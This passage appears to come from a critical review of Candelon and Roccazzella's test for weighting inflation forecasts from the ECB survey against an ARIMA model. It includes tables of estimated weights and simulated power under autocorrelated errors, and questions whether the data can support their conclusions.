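|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 0.73 (0.07) | 0.24 (0.20) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.71 (0.10) |
| One common factor | 0.59 (0.02) | 0.29 (0.08) | 0.14 (0.02) | 0.54 (0.07) |
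| Shrunk toward a diagonal matrix | 0.69 (0.03) | 0.25 (0.08) | 0.10 (0.02) | 0.57 (0.07) |

Adding 2022, when inflation rose to 8.4 per cent, moved most of the weight from the ECB to the ARIMA model. Candelon and Roccazzella interpret this as the ECB's forecasts becoming less informative, and relate it to uncertainty about inflation and to monetary policy. The data are thin for such a conclusion, because four quarterly forecasts share each annual outcome and the 56 quarters therefore contain only 14 outcomes. The 12-quarter windows they use to trace the ECB's weight over time contain only about three outcomes with which to weight nine forecasts.

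They also simulated, with nine forecasts, how often their test detects a forecaster who deserves a positive weight. The table gives the detection rate, corrected for the test's tendency to reject too often in small samples.

| Observations | Weight 0.1, independent errors | Weight 0.25, independent errors | Weight 0.1, autocorrelated errors | Weight 0.25, autocorrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
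| 28 | 19% | 69% | 12% | 43% |
| 56 | 32% | 95% | 18% | 71% |
| 112 | 59% | 100% | 31% | 93% |

In the last two columns, 75 per cent of each error carries over into the next. With errors that persistent, a record as long as the whole ECB survey would be enough to detect a weight of 0.1 less than a third of the time, even though that weight is six times an equal share in a panel of 60.

Candelon and Roccazzella extend the test to panels with more forecasters than observations by assuming that most of the true weights are zero. Giannone and colleagues found that kind of sparsity in only one of their six economic data sets.
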